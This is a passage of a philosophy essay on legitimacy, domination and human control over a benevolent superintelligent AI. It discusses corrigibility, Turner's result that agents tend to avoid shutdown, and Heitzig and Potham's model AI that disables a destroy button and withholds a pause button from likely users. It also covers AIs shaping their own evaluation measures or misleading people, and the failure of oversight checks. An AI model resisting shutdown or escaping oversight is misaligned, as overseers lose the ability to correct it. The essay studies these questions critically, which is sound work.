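Luck's dominator is supposed to interfere only when that is right, so we have to assume that it knows what is right. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that knowing best does not by itself entitle anyone to rule. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Arguing that an AI ought to be in charge because it has much better judgment than ours would be an instance of it.

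A doctor may know far better than her patient what is wrong with him, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Writing in Cato Unbound (2006) against the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund objects to using expertise as that basis. He argues that if whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, we would only need to find out whether Catholicism is true to know whether Catholics had a right to rule, and Catholics with enough power could decide that question for themselves.

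Estlund thinks expertise can justify political authority, but only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. Those views can be mistaken but not crazy or vicious, so a Nazi's objection would have no weight. He suspects that no group's claim to know better than everyone else would meet this standard.

A superintelligent AI might come closer to meeting Estlund's standard than any human group. If its diagnoses had proved right for decades, it might be unreasonable to doubt its medical knowledge. But political decisions usually also involve moral questions, such as how to weigh liberty against safety, and people can't check the answers against results as they can check a diagnosis. A lack of objections wouldn't show that the AI had met the standard either, because if it supplied most of what people read, it might have produced their willingness to accept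 its expertise.

Estlund's distinction also applies to Luck's story. A passer-by may stop a man from beating a stranger without having any right to govern the man. Likewise, the AI could be justified in stopping a genocidal attack without being entitled to hold power over everyone for centuries beforehand. Luck's story supports the intervention, but we need a further argument to show that the AI ought to hold that power permanently.

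Lazar makes a similar point about existing technology. He argues that power over people is justified only if it serves good ends, follows proper procedures, and is held by the right people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would weigh privacy against public health. Lazar sets aside whether they chose well, because he thinks the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

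In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that better judgment can give someone authority over others, within limits. On his "service conception", someone normally has authority over you if you would do better at acting on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by weighing those reasons yourself. A person can therefore have authority over you in one matter and not in another. Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although most of her neighbours are. He also restricts authority to matters in which it is more important to get things right than to decide for oneself.

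Without that restriction, a superintelligent AI's better judgment would give it authority over nearly everything, including whom people should marry. With it, Ben may have good reason to obey the AI about which medicines he can safely combine, but not about whether to give up the cello. Estlund would still object to giving the AI political authority on this basis. Raz's test is whether people would in fact do better by following it, but Estlund also requires that reasonable people could accept that they would.

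Raz's account concerns when Ben ought to follow the AI's directives and leaves open whether he is able to refuse them. Suppose the AI knows the right dose of his heart medicine and he would do best to take what it prescribes. It would have legitimate authority over him about the dose, even if all it could do was send him a reminder. If it could also lock the medicine cabinet, and he had no way to get the lock removed, it would dominate him as well, even though the dose would be just as correct.

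## Whether human control removes an AI's power over people

Suppose Ben gets a key to the medicine cabinet. The AI can still lock the door when it thinks he has taken enough, but he can open it again, so the AI no longer dominates him in this choice. It also has little power over him here, because it can't make him comply, though its reminders may still influence him. If the problem with a benevolent AI is that its power is uncontrolled, then giving control to the people subject to that power seems to solve it completely.

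Making a key to a cabinet is easy, but it is much harder to say what would give people similar control over a superintelligent AI that runs the electricity grid and the hospitals, or who should have that control.

### An AI that lets people switch it off

AI researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by people, and they don't expect AIs to be corrigible by default. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that in a range of situations, an agent does best on most reward functions (numerical specifications of a goal) by keeping its options open and avoiding deactivation. An agent that has been switched off can't do much for any goal, kind or malicious. A kind AI might therefore resist shutdown because it expects people to suffer without it.

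Suppose researchers overcome this and build an AI that lets people switch it off because it wants to leave them in control. Ana might likewise sincerely promise to give Ben his account back whenever he asks. But the bank would still follow only her instructions, so when he asked, she would have to decide to keep her promise. An AI that could resist shutdown but chooses not to is in the same position as Ana.

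When an AI accepts shutdown purely out of goodwill, the restraint depends on the agent it is supposed to restrain. A tribunal's control also depends on people's willingness to comply. If it orders the bank to pay Ben, he gets his money only because the clerks are willing to carry out the order. But the tribunal is restraining Ana, not the clerks, and if one clerk refused, another could make the payment.

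Ana's promise is still worth something, because if Ben takes her up on it today, the bank can change its instructions tonight and he will no longer need her goodwill. Similarly, while an AI accepts correction, people could set limits that don't depend on its consent, for instance by making sure the hospitals can run without it.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost compares a corrigible AI with the dictators of the Roman Republic, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that these dictators had only a limited advantage over other Romans, lived among people who expected them to step down, and would have faced consequences if they hadn't. So Cincinnatus had outside pressure to resign as well as a good character.

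A superintelligent AI might feel no such pressure, and Rost considers what else could keep it correctable. It might value accepting constraints, but giving an AI the right values is the unsolved problem of alignment. Its design might make the constraints impossible to get around, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system this capable. It might lack the ability to get around them, but then it wouldn't be the vastly superior AI in question. Rost also allows that an AI might reason its way to accepting correction, because it sees that it can govern well only if people trust it.

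If an AI accepts correction because of its values or reasoning, people still rely on what it decides. If it accepts correction because it needs people's trust, it might stop once it no longer needs that trust. Correction would stop depending on the AI's decisions only if its design were unbreakable or it lacked the ability to resist.

At present, people mostly rely on AI models being too limited to cause catastrophic harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens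 as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but also judged that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### Why a central bank is easier to control

Governments already give power to people who know more than they do. Legislators let central bankers set interest rates, although few legislators could do the job. Rost attributes the success of this arrangement to three checks: the bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its leaders have to answer questions in the legislature, and politicians can eventually replace them. These checks work independently, so a governor who explains himself badly in public still has to face a committee and may lose his post. The committee's members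 don't need to be economists, because they have economists on their staff and can see for themselves whether inflation is close to its target.

Rost argues that with a superintelligent AI, all three checks would fail, because each requires overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves. Publishing its reasoning would be little use if nobody could follow it. Its answers to a committee would help only if the members could evaluate them, and penalties would work only if the AI couldn't evade them.

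Suppose an AI reorganizes a country's hospitals and waiting times fall. A committee asks whether they would have fallen further under a different plan, but only the AI can make that comparison. It may also know better than the committee whether waiting times reflect what patients care about. Rost worries that such an AI could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it.

Contestation seems to fail for the same reason. People can't challenge an interference as arbitrary unless they can recognize it as arbitrary, and Rost thinks Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Better tools might solve the problem if the AI's reasoning is merely opaque, meaning that we can't yet read it, but not if it is incomprehensible, meaning that humans couldn't follow it even with full access.

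This argument is strongest for reviews and weaker for vetoes. A patient can refuse an operation without following the surgeon's reasoning, and residents of a flood plain can vote to stay there without checking the AI's calculations. The decision is still theirs, even if it may be a bad one. The residents would need more understanding to notice that the AI had misled them or left a good option off the ballot. If it offered them three sites for a new town, they could reject all three and never learn of a fourth. People might therefore keep control over particular decisions that they can recognize and refuse, even if they could no longer judge the AI's policies as a whole.

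A veto also has to work in practice. How far people can control an AI depends on what it is connected to as well as how clever it is. Rost doubts that people could override an AI that exceeds their abilities, but a brilliant prisoner can be held for life by less brilliant people who control the doors. Still, it is hard to be sure that a much cleverer agent hasn't found a way out that nobody else has thought of.

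Rost also considers the objection that the argument is circular. The argument takes its standards from democratic and republican theories, which assume that citizens can understand and challenge those who govern them, so an AI defined as far beyond human understanding seems bound to fail those standards. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass the test of accountability, while an algorithm that American courts have used to predict reoffending partly fails the test of legitimacy. But a test that distinguishes well among human institutions could still be impossible for any superintelligence to pass.

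Rost's other reply, which is more convincing, is to state the assumptions openly and ask whether the AI or the theory is at fault for each failure. Rost concludes that legitimacy and non-domination need new theory, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of a vastly superior agent.

An AI that nobody can check dominates people by definition. This circularity is harmless, because the claim that nobody could check a superintelligent AI still needs evidence.

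### How much depends on the AI

Control can also be partial, so it helps to have a way of measuring how much people stand to lose if an AI stops cooperating. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment* in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens afterwards. In a deterministic case, where each action has one certain result, this is just the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about:

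empowerment = log₂(number of outcomes)

In an invented example, an AI runs the trains and shops in Ben's town. If it cooperates, he can achieve any of eight outcomes on a free Saturday, such as visiting a friend, buying cello strings or playing in a quartet in the next town. If it refuses, he can only stay at home or walk in the park.

If the AI cooperates: log₂ 8 = 3 bits

If the AI refuses: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

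Ben's power to act is high, and may be higher than before the AI came. But 2 of his 3 bits depend on the AI's will.

Now give Ben an override that forces the AI to serve him. It works 90% of the time, and he can see immediately whether it has worked. If the AI refuses, his expected empowerment is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 bits

The override cuts his expected loss from 2 bits to 0.2, though the AI is no kinder than before. The 0.2 figure assumes he can see whether the override worked before he chooses a trip. If he had to choose first, and was stuck at home when the override failed, his empowerment would be only about 2.6 bits.

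The 90% has to be the override's success rate when the AI is trying to refuse. If engineers test the override a thousand times on a willing AI and it works nine hundred times, they have learned little about whether it would work on an AI that opposed them. Someone who measures freedom by the odds would also multiply the loss by the chance of a refusal. If that chance is one in a thousand, Ben's expected loss is only 0.002 bits even without an override, so the override hardly seems worth installing, but for republicans it still makes a large difference.

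The 2 bits measure how far the AI can constrain Ben, which is part of its power over him, but they don't show whether it dominates him. If the town had no trains or shops before the AI arrived, a refusal might be more like a friend who stops offering lifts than like Ana blocking his money. But once people have taken jobs and made friends along the railway line, travelling is an ordinary part of their lives, and it is harder to call each journey a favour.

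Counting outcomes also leaves out how much each one matters. If the AI blocked one of the eight outcomes, Ben would lose 3 − log₂ 7, or about 0.2 bits, even if that outcome was getting to a hospital. We need some view of people's interests to say how great the power is, as with Lukes's two judges.

A researcher who calculated only the first figure, 3 bits, would miss Ben's dependence on the AI, because that figure is calculated with the AI's help held fixed. Ben would also score 3 bits if he ran the trains himself. Similarly, a slave whose master never refuses him anything could score as highly as a free man. To detect the dependence, the researcher has to repeat the calculation with the AI, or the master, behaving differently.

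Turner prefers another measure, called POWER. Roughly, an agent's POWER in a situation is how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In a simple case, the agent picks one of *n* outcomes, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The best outcome is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so Ben's POWER would be 8/9 (about 0.89) with the AI's cooperation and 2/3 (about 0.67) without it.

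Turner is mainly concerned with the POWER of AI agents. POWER averages over possible goals, so it leaves out the goal the AI actually has. Two AIs with the same options therefore have the same POWER, whoever's interests they serve. This fits Lukes's later view that people can be powerful by advancing others' interests.

But POWER measures "power to". An AI that learned to rearrange rocks on an uninhabited moon would gain POWER without gaining power over anyone. To measure its power over Ben, we also have to find out how much its choices affect what he can do.

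### An AI that tries to empower people

Some people hope to avoid the problem by making human empowerment the AI's own goal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) states that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control. It also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, worked out what an AI would do if its goal were to increase human power. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability that she would achieve it, without trying to guess which goal she has. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm to get her power in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses,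 with four possible results in all, she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, because squaring lowers the score for uncertain outcomes. The AI then combines everyone's scores, giving extra weight to people with the least power.

In a small simulation, a locked door separated a person from the place she wanted to reach. The AI didn't know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. Heitzig and Potham also expect such an AI to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible and to make binding commitments so that people can plan.

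The reason for the commitments is close to republican thinking. In the 2025 model, people plan as if the AI will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so it can help them by ruling actions out. But when the AI calculates how much power people have, it uses its actual policy, not the worst case. It therefore treats its continued help as fixed and counts it as part of their power.

An AI designed to preserve people's power may still take away their ability to switch it off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) considers an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The AI usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the AI's help. It usually, but not always, leaves the pause button working. In one numerical case, the AI's help raises a person's baseline power from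 90 bits to 100, and the AI leaves her the pause button only if the chance that she will press it, whenever she can, is below about one in eleven.

So the AI takes the button away from the people most likely to use it. In Heitzig and Potham's approximation, the highest chance of being stopped that the AI will accept is roughly 1 divided by the number of bits it adds, so an AI that added 50 bits would accept a chance of only about one in fifty. The more good it does, the less willing it is to let people stop it. They acknowledge this and aren't sure that it is undesirable, since the AI resists only when resisting increases human power by their measure. But a button that works only as long as the AI approves of how people use it doesn't give them control, just as a bank card that worked only as long as Ana approved of Ben's spending wouldn't give him control of the money.

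Such an AI might also mislead people about what others will do, if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than it gives, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this would be a problem if people were gaining power too. Suppose new train lines raise Ben's total from 3 bits to 4, but he would still have only 1 bit if the AI refused. He can do more than before, but he also has more to lose. Maximizing his empowerment doesn't prevent this, which may be a reason to want OpenAI's limit on relative capability as well.

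As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could make the AI assume that at each step there is some chance it will break down, or become corrupted and start to minimize human power. It would then have a reason not to let people depend on it too much, and might help Ben to keep a car as well as a train ticket. This is an improvement, because the AI has to consider what people could do if its own behaviour changed. But its designers still choose the probability it assigns to such a change, and if they choose a very small one, the AI may not help Ben to keep the car.

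### Who holds the override

Suppose the company that developed the AI holds the override in Ben's town, instead of Ben. The override makes the AI follow the company's orders 90% of the time. If the AI turned against Ben and the company helped him, he could expect to lose only 0.2 bits. But if the company turned against him while the AI was still willing to help, he could expect to lose 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits, so the override that protects him from the AI also puts him in the company's power.

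A developer who could only switch the AI off would also have power over people. If the hospitals couldn't run without the AI, the developer could win almost any concession by threatening to stop it, just as Ana could attach conditions to Ben's rent. By Lazar's test, an AI under effective control is a tool, and whoever controls it has the power. Safety research that makes AI easier to control could therefore give a few people far more power over everyone else.

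Rost requires that identifiable human institutions have both the political authority to override or end an AI's role and the abilities needed to use that authority. This rules out an off switch that only the AI company's engineers know how to use. The requirement would still allow a government to hold the switch, but citizens would then need to be able to contest how the government used it.

Outside evaluation is a weaker check, and the METR reviews show how much its terms matter. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. Even so, the public could read the review only because Anthropic allowed it, which put the public in the position Ben is in whenever Ana pays a bill. Anthropic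 could still redact non-public information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so, which made that power harder to use unnoticed.

Even if each person controls their own AI, an assistant that serves one person well can still take power away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

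The bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's goal and abilities. Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered him in 96% of layouts when it worked towards the goal it thought the user had, often by freezing him when he moved near the user, and in 27% when it tried to maximize the user's empowerment. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner. The assistant could have moved it but never did, because the user had nothing to gain.

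Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's. In the 106 layouts where an assistant maximizing only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, this one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved considerably less.

These are toy worlds with fixed models of human behaviour, so the percentages don't carry over to real assistants. But they show that one person's obedient assistant can shut another person in even when nobody intends any harm. If an AI affects a whole town, giving each resident a private override may only produce conflicting orders. The residents would need a shared procedure for deciding what the AI may do, much as Pettit requires citizens to share control of the state.

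### Handing over tasks and handing over government

The argument among AI companies in November 2026 was partly about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

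Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to Castro, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

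Amodei replied that the Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" to position themselves commercially and politically while changing little about what they were building. Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

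Amodei's distinction is useful. If Ben tells a self-driving car to take him to the station, the car chooses the route, but he has chosen the destination and can ask it to stop. It has completed a task for him without gaining much power over him. An AI that decided which journeys were worth making would govern him, even if it chose well.

But tasks can add up to something like government. The AI in Ben's town only sells tickets, drives trains and stocks shelves, and 2 of his 3 bits still depend on it. This is because it performs nearly all the tasks and nobody else is ready to take over, not because of any single task. So we need to ask whether people could take back all the tasks together, as well as any one of them.

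Rost describes how this might happen with everyone's approval. A legislature sees that an AI has done well in one field and gives it another. Each decision is democratic, but the legislature ends up with less and less to decide. A crisis can speed this up, because people are likely to approve afterwards if the AI exceeds its mandate and succeeds.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence in this way without any AI seeking power. In their view, economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. If AI replaces people as workers and decision-makers, institutions lose that reason to serve them. People might keep the formal right to switch the systems off but be unable to use it without stopping food deliveries.

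Public acceptance of a future in which machines run society would be poor evidence that people wanted it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that this future is coming. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

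In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) responds to Amodei's appeal to democratic processes by objecting that nobody voted for the companies to try to build machines that can replace people, and that nobody would if they had the chance. The second claim is speculative, but the objection raises a good question about when people get to vote. If citizens first got to vote on an AI after their hospitals and food supply depended on it, they would be free to reject it only in the sense that Ben is free to defy Ana and lose his home.
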